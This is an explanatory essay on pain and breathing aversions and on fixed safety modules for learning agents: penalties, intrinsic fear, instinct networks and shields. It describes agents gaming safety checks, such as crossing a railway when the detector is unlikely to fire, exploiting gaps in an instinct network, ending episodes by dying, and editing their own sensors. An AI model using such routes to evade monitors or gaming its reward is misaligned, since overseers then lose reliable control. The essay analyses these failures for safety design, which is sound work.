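In the late 1960s, researchers found that electrically stimulating the area around the periaqueductal gray strongly reduced animals' responses to pain. A later team injected an excitatory chemical at 331 sites in the brains of rats. Injections in the lateral and ventrolateral periaqueductal gray relieved pain especially well, but many also made the rats run about and cry out. Stimulating the medulla relieved pain without the agitation. Both the relief and the running would help an animal escape an attacker, since pain could interrupt its flight.

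The ventrolateral periaqueductal gray, which is more active during inescapable pain, relieves pain through the brain's own opioids. The lateral periaqueductal gray responds more to escapable pain and uses endocannabinoids to release its output cells from inhibition. The vLGN appears to do something similar when mice learn to ignore a looming disk.

The control affects some kinds of pain more than others. In *Top down control of spinal sensorimotor circuits essential for survival*, Koutsikou, Apps and Lumb (2017) report that the periaqueductal gray suppresses signals in slow nerve fibres, which carry aching or burning pain, but spares or strengthens signals in faster fibres, which carry sharp, well-localised pain. They suggest that this removes a distraction while keeping the information an animal needs to guide its movements. If so, the pathway is poorly suited to abolishing all pain.

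Imaging studies have found changes in these brain regions when a placebo relieves pain, so expectation probably works partly through the same system. But the amount of brain activity does not measure how much relief a person gets. The brainstem can also adjust pain without input from the cortex. Henderson and colleagues cite human imaging in which activity shifted from the prefrontal cortex to the periaqueductal gray as a threat came closer, which suggests that deliberate control may be weakest when danger is nearest.

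### Four possible sources of resistance

A signal that grows until the person responds can outlast any partial suppression. The weighted sum from the previous section shows why. Suppose the learned value of holding on is 1, and the unlearned tendency against it starts at 0 and grows by 0.1 every second. The person breathes when the two parts cancel out, at

*t* = (1 − *w*) / (0.1*w*)

seconds. With *w* at 0.2, that is 40 seconds. Halving *w* to 0.1 postpones the breath to 90 seconds, and halving it again postpones it to 190. Only *w* = 0 removes the breakpoint altogether. A constant aversion is easier to defeat, because once the learned value outweighs it, the person can hold out indefinitely. The growing signal still has to win before the oxygen runs out. If the person would faint at 150 seconds, a weight of 0.05 is already low enough to be dangerous.

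The numbers are invented, but breath-holding behaves much like this. Distraction and practice delay the breath but don't remove the urge, the involuntary contractions keep growing, and a single breath brings relief. The patients who could not sense the gases often did not reach a breakpoint before the experimenters intervened. A growing signal is therefore the best-supported explanation for the limit on breath-holding. It explains pain less well, because some of the brain's responses to prolonged pain reduce the pain signal.

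The second possibility is that the cortex cannot control some of the aversion's outputs. This is partly true of breathing. People cannot stop the brainstem rhythm, and if they hold their breath long enough, they cannot stop the diaphragm from contracting. But trained divers can still keep their throats closed, so the cortex still controls the output that matters most. With pain, much of the cortex's influence on the spinal cord goes through brainstem circuits that also respond to other inputs, which may limit what a decision to ignore pain can achieve.

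Redundant routes also help preserve an aversion. Losing the amygdala did not prevent panic from carbon dioxide. Five patients without carotid bodies, the only known sensors for low blood oxygen in people, still reached a point where they could no longer hold their breath, although in ordinary air they held it 54% longer than healthy people. Redundancy protects well against the loss of one sensor or brain area, but less well against suppression at a point the routes share. The effects of amygdala stimulation suggest that such a point exists for breathing.

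Fainting might return control of breathing to the brainstem, because an unconscious person cannot hold their breath on purpose. This cannot explain the usual breakpoint, which comes long before fainting. Fainting may save someone who holds their breath too long on land, but underwater the next breath can drown them. Breathing also restarts only if the brainstem can still generate its rhythm. Harmata and colleagues describe epilepsy patients who stopped breathing after a seizure and died without starting again.

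### Defeating the signal indirectly

People can defeat these aversions completely by indirect means, without changing the circuits that produce them. A local anaesthetic can stop pain signals before they reach the spinal cord, and a general anaesthetic removes the experience of pain during surgery. A swimmer who hyperventilates postpones the urge to breathe without unusual willpower.

The four sources of resistance mainly protect against a decision to ignore the signal, and offer little protection against someone who understands where the signal comes from and can interfere with it. A rat in pain cannot anaesthetise its own nerves. People can numb theirs, but they had to discover anaesthetics first and usually need someone else to administer them. An AI agent that could edit its own sensors or code might not need help to block the signal.

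Blocking the feeling of suffocation doesn't always remove the reflex. Harmata and colleagues tested one patient who was under general anaesthetic but still breathing on his own. After one stimulation stopped his breathing, his carbon dioxide level rose, and he then breathed faster and more deeply until it came down. The anaesthetic had removed his awareness of suffocation, but his brainstem could still respond to the rise in carbon dioxide.

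Blocking the signal does not remove the danger either. During surgery, an anaesthetist watches for harm that the patient can no longer feel. A swimmer who hyperventilates alone delays the urge to breathe and has nobody watching for the danger.

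## A fixed aversion used as a training signal

Pain makes an animal pull away and teaches it to keep its distance next time. Engineers can give an AI agent only the teaching part. A fixed module checks for danger and issues a penalty when it finds any, and the agent's learning component trains on this penalty together with the task rewards. The module does not directly control the agent's actions.

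Reinforcement learning, the usual method for training agents by reward, often relies on this calculation:

δ = *r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)

Here *s* is the situation the agent was in and *s*′ is the one it has just reached. *V* is the agent's estimate of the reward still to come from a situation, and *r* is the reward it has just received. The discount γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. If things went better than the agent estimated, δ is positive, so the agent raises *V*(*s*) and becomes more likely to repeat what it did.

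The fixed module affects only *r*. The engineer also fixes γ and the formula, but the agent learns both values of *V* and the policy that chooses its actions. The aversion therefore enters the calculation as one number, which other numbers can outweigh.

### The penalty as a price

Suppose a delivery robot can take a short cut across a railway line. The fixed module subtracts 10 whenever the robot steps onto the track, and the short cut earns 12 in task reward. The total is *r* = 12 − 10 = 2. If *V* starts at zero and the trip ends with the crossing, δ is +2, so the robot learns to cross. The module has worked as designed, but its penalty can only deter crossings that earn less than 10 in task reward.

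Unreliable detection lowers the expected penalty for crossing. If the detector fires on half of crossings, the expected penalty falls from 10 to 5, so a crossing worth 6 brings an average gain of 1. Delay also weakens the penalty. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a penalty of 10 that arrives ten steps after the decision counts for about 3.5.

The robot's policy also determines when and where the detector has to work. Suppose a crossing earns 6, and the detector works much better in daylight.

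| Time of crossing | Detector fires | Average penalty | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 90% | 9 | −3 |
| Night | 10% | 1 | +5 |

Training will teach the robot to cross at night, because night crossings turn out better. The robot doesn't need a concept of a detector to learn this. The module's function *f* has not changed, but the robot has learned to give it inputs *x* that seldom trigger it.

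An obvious remedy is a larger penalty. In *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) calculate how large it must be for a self-driving car. The best possible return for a car that ends in a safety violation must be lower than the worst possible return for one that stays safe. Suppose each step earns between 0 and 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99. Without a small term for the agent's own fear signal, their formula gives a minimum penalty of about 10.6 if the car can collect full reward for ten steps before it crashes, and about 173 if it can do so for 100 steps.

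This guarantee holds only if the crash is certain to happen and certain to be detected. A manoeuvre with a 1% chance of a crash incurs, on average, only 1% of the penalty, so the agent may still choose it. If the detector misses half of all crashes, the penalty has to more than double. No penalty is large enough to deter a kind of harm that the detector never registers.

### How a hardwired signal reaches learned concepts

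In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, Byrnes describes a hardwired steering subsystem that has no direct access to learned concepts. One reader of his series wrote that a simple brainstem circuit could reward eating sugar, but not "increasing human flourishing".

Byrnes uses a large set of learned predictors to explain how people can dread a tax bill. These predictors are mostly in the striatum and nearby structures, including part of the amygdala. Each one receives signals from the cortex and learns to forecast one thing, such as pain, the release of a stress hormone or the need to salivate. If a pattern of thought tends to come before harm, the predictor learns to respond to that pattern. Its output goes to a known place in the steering subsystem, which can use the forecast without interpreting the thought behind it.

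Byrnes models the steering subsystem's use of these forecasts as a switch, though he expects the real mechanism to be less clear-cut. The subsystem usually acts on the forecast. When it has strong evidence of its own, it overrides the forecast, and the difference between the forecast and the overriding signal corrects the predictor. In his main example, a predictor controls the production of digestive enzymes. The hardwired circuit overrides it if the animal is eating without enough enzymes, or if enzymes have been flowing for a long time and no food has come. When someone goes upstairs for a warm sweater, the brainstem has no strong evidence of its own until the sweater is on. Until then, it acts on the predictor's positive forecast, which keeps the person climbing.

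This arrangement gives the learned part a lot of freedom. While the steering subsystem accepts the predictor's forecast, that forecast is also the predictor's training target. If the situation does not change, the error is therefore zero and the predictor learns nothing. Only the vetoes supply information from outside, and they may be rare.

A veto can also end a fear. Byrnes cites the psychotherapist David Burns, who was afraid of heights when he was at school. A teacher had him stand on top of a 12-foot ladder, and after about 15 minutes of terror the fear suddenly disappeared. Byrnes suggests that a hardwired circuit in the brainstem eventually stopped sustaining the alarm because nothing was happening, and that the predictors in the amygdala learned from this correction to stop triggering the fear. He calls this explanation "speculation piled on top of speculation".

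Another reader doubted that a predictor could safely train on its own output. If it predicts 300 milliseconds ahead, any output that repeats every 300 milliseconds will match itself, so the predictor could oscillate without producing an error. Byrnes agreed that there would be no error but thought a predictor would be unlikely to learn this pattern, because its connections change slowly and the same input should keep producing the same output. The reader objected that slow learning would fail if vetoes were rare. A veto that lasts one second a week, for instance, takes up about one part in 600,000 of the time. Byrnes answered that a veto probably lasts longer than that, at least five or ten seconds in the case of the ladder, and that the brain can replay the memory later.

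Byrnes's reply makes the slow learning plausible, but he has only reasoned through the circuit and hasn't simulated it. The exchange also shows that his account depends heavily on the vetoes coming at the right moments, because a hardwired aversion to injury can't correct a mistaken forecast of safety until something hurts.

A third reader challenged Byrnes's argument that people could not act as the steering subsystem of an advanced AI. Byrnes had reasoned that they would have to grade thoughts they could not interpret, like judging Magnus Carlsen's chess from a list of the connections in his brain. The reader pointed out that Carlsen's own steering subsystem doesn't understand his chess either, and suggested that people could train predictors for outcomes they do understand, such as the future climate, and judge the AI's plans by those forecasts. Byrnes accepted the point and revised the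 passage. The reader admitted that a complete list of the outcomes people care about might be too hard to write.

A simple fixed signal can create an aversion to complicated concepts through learned predictors. The aversion is then only as reliable as those predictors, which may be wrong about new situations.

Byrnes also disagrees with the standard method about what *V* should predict. The standard method uses *V* to estimate the sum of all future rewards, but he thinks the brain comes closer to predicting only the next hardwired signal, whenever it arrives. He notes that he doesn't remember a stubbed toe that hurt for 40 seconds as twice as bad as one that hurt for 20.

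The effect of the penalty depends on whether the agent adds up future signals or predicts only the next one. Suppose the robot gets the penalty of 10 on the track and the reward of 12 only on the far side. An agent that adds them up expects +2 and crosses, but one that predicts only the next signal expects −10 and stays away, however large the later reward is. If the reward came first, the second agent would expect +12 and ignore the penalty to come. Byrnes thinks the brain does something between the two, and that the choice matters little for his wider theory.

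### An evaluator that only evolution can change

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*, simulated creatures that had to find food and avoid predators. Each creature inherited two neural networks. The evaluation network rated how good the creature's situation was. Its connections stayed fixed for life and changed only between generations, through mutation and selection. The action network chose the creature's moves and learned from the ratings, becoming more likely to repeat a move that led to a better one. Populations that could both learn and evolve did better than those that could do only one.

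The evaluation network is a fixed module in the strict sense, but its evaluations can still be wrong. Ackley and Littman described an effect they called shielding, in which natural selection has less opportunity to remove faults in one of the two networks when the other makes a creature behave well. For example, if creatures are born with good reflexes for escaping predators, their evaluation networks could come to rate predators favourably without much harm at first. The fault would become dangerous if a creature lived long enough near predators to learn from those ratings.

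This is possible because selection acts on the evaluation network only through the creature's behavior. A more recent model, in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025), also separates learning from heredity. What an individual learns affects only how many offspring it has, and never alters the information it passes on.

Engineers could run into shielding when they test a penalty module. If a trained agent already avoids danger for some other reason, its good behaviour is weak evidence that the module would penalise the right things. Engineers would have to test the module directly, including on dangerous situations that the agent normally avoids.

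A permanently fixed evaluator can also become outdated. The review *Learning and evolution* reports that combining learning with evolution is a significant advantage in changing environments. In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, Bailey (2024) lets the rewards themselves change during a simulation. When survival required it, the population abandoned a behaviour that its rewards had originally encouraged. This flexibility helps if the original reward was a mistake, but it could also remove a sound safety aversion from an agent.

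### Agents that forget why they were careful

A penalty can fail even when no reward outweighs it. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) demonstrated this with a simple game. A player moves left or right on a hill and earns more the higher it stands, but falls off if it goes too far. The best strategy is to climb almost to the edge and then turn back.

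Their agent was a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each action. It quickly learned to avoid the edge. But as it stopped falling, falls disappeared from the store of recent experience it trained on. Without those examples, its estimates drifted until it always moved right, and it fell again. Lipton and colleagues point out that a larger penalty for falling doesn't solve this problem, because the penalty has no effect once the training data contains no falls.

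Their remedy, called intrinsic fear, is a second network that estimates the probability of a catastrophe within a set number of steps. The agent trains towards the target

*y* = *r* + max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − λ*F*(*s*′)

where *Q* is the agent's estimate of an action's value, *F* is the fear network's estimate of the danger and λ sets the size of the penalty. Whenever a catastrophe happens, the program stores the steps just before it in a permanent list of dangerous situations. It stores earlier steps in a list of safe ones. The fear network trains on equal numbers from both, so it keeps seeing old dangers however rarely the agent meets them now.

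On the hill, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. Showing an ordinary agent its past catastrophes more often did not help, which suggests that the advance warning matters. In a second game, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, some fear networks gave a warning only during the last five moves, when it was too late to save the pole. In the more successful runs, the network often indicated moderate danger earlier.

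The fear network continues to learn throughout training. The permanent parts are the list of past dangers and the rule that recognises a catastrophe once it has happened. The agent's later success cannot erase the list, so the aversion can persist without fixed parameters in the network. The agent must still experience some catastrophes to fill the list, which is acceptable in a game but not on a real road.

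Intrinsic fear is also still a penalty that reward can outweigh. In the Atari game Seaquest, a diver shoots fish and must surface for oxygen. Agents with intrinsic fear scored higher than ordinary ones but lost lives at a similar rate. Lipton and colleagues suggest that these agents may have learned to trade lives for points.

Their mathematical guarantee doesn't rule this out, because it limits how much the fear can lower the average reward but not how many catastrophes occur. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy is in a danger zone at most 1% of the time, a λ of 0.5 lowers the average reward by at most 0.005.

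### A threshold for fear

In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) studied a danger that an agent cannot learn to avoid by trial and error. The agent has to reach a goal along a simulated pavement, and stepping into the street ends the episode without a penalty. As a substitute for a parent's warning, the researchers trained a separate fear network on 38 short sequences of approaching the street and 38 harmless ones. The agent then received a penalty whenever its recent steps resembled the dangerous sequences closely enough to pass a threshold.

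| Version of the agent | Average episode length (maximum 150 steps) |
|---|---|
| No fear | 115 |
| Fear of single images, no threshold | 61 |
| Fear of sequences, low threshold (0.25) | 129 |
| Fear of sequences, middle threshold (0.60) | 135 |
| Fear of sequences, high threshold (0.95) | 108 |

A low threshold makes the agent fearful of anything that loosely resembles the danger, and Sanchez and colleagues compare this to an anxiety disorder. The figures support the comparison only weakly. Episodes were longest with the middle threshold, but the spreads of episode lengths for the low and middle thresholds overlap. Episodes with the high threshold were slightly shorter than with no fear. None of these agents learned the task well. Their average reward for reaching the goal was at most 0.001, compared with 0.769 for a method that started from a known good policy.

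In the second row, a fixed penalty produced the opposite of what its designers wanted. This version, based on an earlier design, penalised the agent at least slightly at every step. The penalties averaged about 30 per episode, or roughly 0.5 per step, so at that rate they would have totalled about 73 if the agent had survived all 150 steps. Stepping into the street carried no penalty and stopped the penalties, so the agent learned to end the episode early by dying.

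### Fear in driving agents

Hu and colleagues' driving agent, called SAGE, calculates its fear from a learned model of the road. Several networks predict what will happen after an action, and the fear signal is

*F* = β*ĉ* + (1 − β)*σ̂*

where *ĉ* is the predicted probability of a safety violation, *σ̂* is the model's uncertainty and β sets the balance between them. The agent can therefore fear an unfamiliar situation before anything has gone wrong there. But if the model is confident and mistaken, both terms will be low.

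SAGE also adjusts the weight λ on its fear. The engineer sets a target for the average level of fear, and λ rises while the agent exceeds it. This improves on a constant weight because the penalty keeps growing if the agent keeps entering danger for reward. But λ falls when fear stays below the target, so a long quiet stretch can weaken the aversion, as successful foraging could make a mouse too bold in the earlier example of the hawk. Because the target applies only to the average, it can also allow rare but severe danger. With a target of 0.1, an agent could be at maximum fear for a tenth of the time and at none for the rest.

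Hu and colleagues tested the agent on 100 simulated scenarios based on recorded traffic and on versions of them in which other cars drove more dangerously. The table shows the share of drives that ended in a collision.

| Agent | Ordinary traffic | Dangerous traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Standard agent without fear | 21.2% | 43.8% |
| FNI-RL, an earlier agent with a fear signal | 12.4% | 29.0% |
| SAGE | 8.8% | 13.2% |

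SAGE drove only about 5% more slowly than the standard agent in dangerous traffic, so slower driving is unlikely to explain most of the difference. The fear penalty may not explain it either, because during training SAGE also handed control to an expert driving program whenever its fear level passed a threshold, and learned from what the expert did.

Rong, Yin and colleagues (2026) test the penalty more directly in *Brain-SAD*. Their agent imagines several possible futures for each action and penalizes the action according to the danger it finds in them. In one comparison at a simulated junction, they used only the agent's everyday policy, with and without this fear penalty. With the penalty, 97.3% of drives ended without a collision, compared with 93.6% without it. At a simpler junction, the figures were 97.8% and 96.7%. These are averages over three rounds of 150 drives, so the gap at the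 simpler junction is fewer than two drives per round.

FNI-RL learns its fear signal during training, but Rong and colleagues criticise that fear as "static" because similar situations always produce similar fear, whatever the car is about to do. In their own agent, fear depends on the planned action, which should help the agent tell a safe manoeuvre from a dangerous one in the same traffic.

The full version of Brain-SAD also has a learned gate. The gate selects an everyday policy, in which fear is only a penalty weighed against reward, unless predicted danger is high, when it selects an emergency policy that restricts the car's actions directly. The gate is trained on the rewards and collisions from past drives, and each drive that ends without a crash pulls it towards the everyday policy. Other parts of the training tie the gate to the current fear signal, which probably limits this drift,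 but Rong and colleagues' comparisons do not test the gate after a very long run without accidents.

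## A fixed module that changes actions directly

A penalty affects behaviour only through what the agent learns from it. Engineers can instead place the fixed module between the policy and the motors, where it changes actions before the agent carries them out. The module can then prevent harm before the policy has learned anything, much as a reflex protects a newborn animal.

Grbic and Risi (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Meta-learned Instincts*, built such a module for a simulated agent and called it an instinct network. The agent has two neural networks. Its policy learns by reinforcement learning, while the instinct network stays the same throughout the agent's lifetime. Both receive the same information about the surroundings. The policy proposes an action, and the instinct network produces an action of its own and a number *s* between 0 and 1. The agent then carries out

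final action = *s* × policy action + (1 − *s*) × instinct action

Grbic and Risi call *s* the suppression signal, although a low *s* suppresses the policy. At *s* = 1 the policy has full control, and at *s* = 0 the instinct network does. Dorfman and Gershman also use a weighted sum of unlearned and learned tendencies, but in Grbic and Risi's system a fixed network sets the weight, so experience cannot lower it directly.

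### When the instinct wins

An action in this world is a small movement in two dimensions, and the instinct network sets a separate *s* for each dimension. For example, if a hazard lies in the positive direction along one dimension, the policy might propose +0.1, the largest movement its average output allows, while the instinct network proposes −0.1.

| *s* | Policy's part | Instinct's part | Final movement |
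|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +0.03 | −0.07 | −0.04 (withdrawal) |
| 0.5 | +0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |
| 0.6 | +0.06 | −0.04 | +0.02 (approach) |

At *s* = 0.6 the instinct slows the agent by four-fifths but doesn't stop the agent. An agent 0.1 away from the hazard reaches it in five steps instead of one. Unless *s* falls as the agent gets closer, the instinct only delays the harm.

At *s* = 0.3 the agent withdraws only because the policy's output is limited. The final movement is 0.3*p* − 0.07, where *p* is the policy's proposal. If the limit were loosened enough, the policy could cancel the instinct with a *p* of about +0.23, and a larger *p* would move the agent towards the hazard, even though the instinct network's weights and output hadn't changed. The protection therefore depends on the limit as well as the fixed weights.

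Even this limit may not always hold. To make the agent explore, the program adds random noise to the policy's average output, and the size of the noise is a learned parameter of the policy. Suppose the average proposal is +0.1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, Grbic and Risi's starting value. The proposal then exceeds +0.23 about 0.4% of the time. If learning doubled the standard deviation, this would happen about 9% of the time, unless the program cut the noisy proposal back to the limit before mixing.

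### What the evolved instinct achieved

Grbic and Risi evolved the instinct network's weights in a simulated population of 480 agents. Each agent inherits an instinct network, starting weights for its policy, and a learning rate. It then faces four tasks, and its policy resets to the inherited weights after each one, so nothing it learns passes to its offspring. The best 10% of agents become the parents of the next generation. The instinct network moves the agent, whereas Ackley and Littman's evaluation network only rated situations.

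The agent starts at the centre of an area with four hazard zones and has 20 steps to reach one of four goals. It can sense the hazards but not the goal, which it has to locate using a reward that rises as the agent gets closer. The agent loses 10 points for every step inside a hazard zone, compared with about 0.6 for a step at the starting distance from the goal.

After evolution, each agent gathered about 4,000 steps of experience with a goal and updated its policy once. The table gives averages over 20 repetitions. The distance score is the negative of the agent's total distance from the goal over an attempt, so a score nearer zero is better. An agent that never left the centre would score about −12.7.

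| Agent | Hazard violations | Distance score |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved policy and instinct | 0.05 | −3.9 |
| Policy evolved without an instinct | 0.03 | −11.3 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 75.9 | −13.3 |
| Evolved policy with its instinct removed | 8.6 | −8.2 |
| Evolved instinct with a random policy | 33.4 | −13.7 |

The contrast between 0.05 and 75.9 exaggerates what the instinct contributed, because evolution had also prepared the policy. Policies that evolved without an instinct had slightly fewer violations still, but they mostly failed to reach the goals. On average they did little better than staying put, although their scores varied widely. The instinct let the agent approach the goals while staying out of the hazards, mainly by redirecting it near a hazard rather than stopping it.

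The last two rows test the evolved policy and the instinct network separately. Without its instinct network, the evolved agent had 8.6 violations, far fewer than plain reinforcement learning, so much of the caution was in the policy's inherited weights. The instinct network more than halved the violations of a random policy but still left 33.4, whereas it almost eliminated violations when paired with the kind of policy it had evolved to correct.

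Learning also changes an agent's policy. The agents in this test made only one update, so their policies had little chance to drift from the ones the instinct had evolved with. A random policy is an extreme substitute for a drifted policy, and it hasn't learned to defeat the instinct. The result still shows that a module with constant weights can protect an agent well or badly, depending on the policy it is paired with.

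### Showing the module the proposed action

The first instinct network did not receive the policy's proposed action as input. Grbic and Risi (2021), in *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks*, added this input so that the network could work with policies it had never encountered. The mixing formula stayed the same, except that a single *s* covers every dimension.

A network that sees the policy's proposal can lower *s* as the proposal gets stronger, so in principle the design depends less on a limit on the policy's output. If the instinct action is −0.1, holding back a proposal of +0.1 requires an *s* of at most 0.5, a proposal of +0.4 requires at most 0.2, and one of +0.9 requires at most 0.1. But the policy now supplies part of the module's input. If some unusual proposal leaves *s* too high, the policy can learn to make that proposal without first moving the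 agent somewhere else.

Grbic and Risi also replaced evolution with a cheaper procedure. They first trained a policy to reach a target in a world without hazards. Then they stopped training it, added hazards, and trained the instinct network to keep this careless policy out of them. The network's reward at each step was

(1 − 100*h*) × *s* × *r* × 15

where *h* is 1 inside a hazard and 0 elsewhere, and *r* is the agent's progress towards the target. Outside the hazards, the network earns most by leaving the policy in control, which discourages it from blocking everything. If the agent advances by 0.01 with *s* at 0.8, the network earns 0.12 on safe ground and loses 11.88 in a hazard.

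As a side effect, the formula gives the network a positive reward when the agent moves away from the target while inside a hazard, because progress is then negative. This may have done little harm in practice because the policy was already good at heading for the target.

The researchers then froze the instinct network and paired it with new, random policies on two other tasks. Both tasks came from a modified version of Safety Gym, OpenAI's set of simulated environments for testing safe exploration. In one, the agent had to press the correct one of four buttons, with eight hazards scattered around. In the other, it had to get past a grid of 20 hazards and push a box to a target.

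Over ten training runs on the button task, agents with the instinct had a median of 608 collisions. Training lasted about 64,500 episodes of 1,000 steps, so this is roughly one collision per 100 episodes. Agents without an instinct collided far more often, even if their policy had already been trained to avoid hazards on another task, though Grbic and Risi show those totals only in plots. The instinct also prevented nearly all collisions on the box task. Agents with it performed about as well on the tasks as the others, but earned a slightly lower reward for pressing buttons because they moved more carefully.

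### If the hazard paid

Neither study rewarded the policy for entering a hazard. In the first, the policy lost 10 points for every step inside one. In the second, it lost 1 point per step on the button task and 10 on the box task. The penalties and the instinct network therefore both discouraged entering hazards, so the low numbers of violations are weak evidence about whether a policy would learn to override the instinct when rewarded for doing so. A direct test would keep the instinct network fixed, remove the penalty, put a reward inside the hazard and train the policy for a long time.

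The outcome of such a test would depend partly on the learning method. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, analysed agents whose chosen actions can differ from the ones they carry out. Some common methods learn as though nothing had interfered. Others learn to avoid interference that lowers their reward, either by seeking situations where it is weaker or by choosing actions that do not trigger it.

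Grbic and Risi's first design seems vulnerable to the second kind of learning. When the mixed action leads to a reward, the update credits the policy's own proposal. A policy rewarded for entering a hazard would tend to repeat any proposal that got the agent there after mixing. It could therefore learn to exploit places where *s* was above 0.5 without having any information about *s*.

An earlier experiment did apply this kind of pressure. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) trained a network to block dangerous moves in Atari games. In Pong, the network worked even against an agent they had previously rewarded for the forbidden move. An early version failed in Road Runner, where the agent could gain points by dying and found a way to do so that the network didn't block.

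### Reflexes that evolution turned down

The instinct network became protective partly because hazard violations lowered the agents' fitness during evolution. If fitness doesn't depend on the harm an aversion prevents, evolution may weaken that aversion.

In *The value of information and the emergence of communication*, Montes-Gonzalez (2026) simulated pairs of small wheeled robots that had to find a patch of food. A robot could detect the food only by driving over it, and could send its partner a one-bit signal. In some experiments, a neural network alone controlled each robot. In others, the network competed for control of the wheels with two hand-built reflexes, one for exploring and one for turning away from obstacles. A selector modelled on the basal ganglia, deep brain structures that help to choose between actions, scored each competitor. The avoidance score was a weighted sum of several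 signals, including one from an obstacle detector with a weight of 0.9.

Montes-Gonzalez then let evolution adjust this weight and 16 other settings of the selector along with the network. The avoidance weight fell to 0.79, 0.53 and 0.61 in three runs. Obstacles also inhibited the network less, and hunger promoted exploration less. He concludes that evolution consistently moved control from the reflexes to the network.

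The reflexes hindered the task. Robots controlled by the network alone spent 59% of their time on the food, compared with 36% for robots with reflexes and evolved settings, and 26% for robots with the original settings. The avoidance reflex treated the partner as an obstacle just when the two robots needed to share the food. That conflict explains only part of the loss, because with the original settings avoidance preceded just 5 of 46 departures from the food. A larger part seems to have come from the reflexes interrupting the search, since they took over in about a third of all steps, mostly away from the food. Evolution selected only for time on the food, so a collision mattered only if it wasted time.

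Evolution may not have targeted the reflexes. A setting that drifts at random has a one in four chance of moving in the same direction in all three runs, so about four of the 17 settings should do so by luck, and Montes-Gonzalez reports three. But all three changes favoured the network, and robots with evolved settings did better than those with the original ones, although only one run used the original settings with the same two reflexes.

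The reflex's strength also depends on more than the weight on the obstacle signal. The network's bid for control, which originally had no effect on the avoidance score, came to affect it with weights of +0.53, +0.31 and −0.81 in the three runs. When the obstacle signal and the bid are both 1, together they contribute 1.32, 0.84 and −0.20 to the score, compared with 0.9 originally. In the third run, the network could therefore cancel the obstacle signal by bidding strongly. In the first, a strong bid made avoidance more likely to win than the reduced weight on the obstacle signal suggests.

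Evolution set all these weights over 150 generations, and the robots' networks did not learn during their lifetimes, so this differs from the learned override that stops a mouse from fleeing. It is more like engineers trying several versions of a system and keeping the one that performs best. The reflex may be fixed within each version, but it can still weaken from one version to the next if the comparison ignores the harm the reflex prevents.

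### Shields

A shield blocks an action instead of weighing it against another. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute a shield in advance from a formal rule and a simplified model of how the environment can behave. The shield can either give the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from, or check the action the agent has chosen and replace it if it might lead to a violation. In the mixing formula, *s* is 1 for a permitted action and 0 for a forbidden one, however strongly the agent proposes it.

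One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. When the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, whether the valve is open or not. To limit wear, the valve has to stay in each new position for at least three seconds.

The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. In the worst case, opening the valve lets in 2 litres a second for three seconds with no outflow. That would raise the level from 93 litres to 99, which is allowed, but from 94 to 100, which the rule forbids. The algorithm works out the 93-litre limit by treating the environment as an opponent that can make any move the model allows, and finding every state from which this opponent could force a violation. The shield then blocks any action that could lead to one of those states.

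A shield and a penalty had clearly different effects in Seaquest. The intrinsic fear penalty hardly changed how often agents lost lives. Alshiekh and colleagues used a shield to make the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, and the shielded agent never broke this rule and scored about as well as an unshielded one. But the shield had the advantage of reading the oxygen level directly from the simulator, while the agent had to learn from the picture on the screen.

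In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) study safety filters, which work much like shields but can also handle continuous quantities such as speed. They call a state safe if the agent can avoid failure indefinitely from there. A perfect filter replaces any action that might take the agent out of the safe states and leaves all other actions alone. They prove that if a perfect filter never changes and the agent starts in a safe state, no policy that any learning method produces can take the agent out of the safe states.

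The proof assumes nothing about the policy's objective, so it covers even a policy trained to reach the hazard. An agent that trains and operates with the same filter can eventually earn as much reward as the best safe policy. Oh and colleagues recorded no violations during training on simulated tasks.

A policy trained with a shield may still be unsafe without it. When the shield replaces a dangerous action and the agent receives the reward for the safe one, that reward does not discourage the policy from proposing the dangerous action again. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore say that a shield that replaces actions has to stay on after training. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) suggests that engineers may discard the shield once the agent has learned an optimal policy. That would be reasonable only if someone had checked which actions the policy proposes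 without the shield. Grbic and Risi's evolved agents had many more violations after their instinct network was removed.

### What a shield's guarantee assumes

The guarantee holds only if the environment fits the model. If the tank's inflow could reach 3 litres a second, the shield would still permit opening the valve at 93 litres, which could bring the level to 102. Alshiekh and colleagues' algorithm counts such a departure from the model as a win for the shield, because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the model.

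A shield also needs accurate information about the agent's state. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review in *Communications of the ACM*, explains that a shield can keep a drone out of every state marked "collision" but cannot ensure that the vision system classifies an object correctly. Engineers can build perception errors into the model, but *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) notes that the conditions an agent meets will never exactly match the data behind that model. *Conformal Safety Shielding* avoids modelling perception itself, but its guarantee still requires a model of the safety-relevant dynamics, carefully collected calibration data and assumptions about the data's distribution.

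A learning agent can make this mismatch worse. If entering a hazard increases the agent's reward, it can learn to do so when the vision system will miss the hazard, as the delivery robot did by crossing the railway at night. The agent still can't override the shield's veto, but the shield never issues one because the vision system hasn't detected the hazard.

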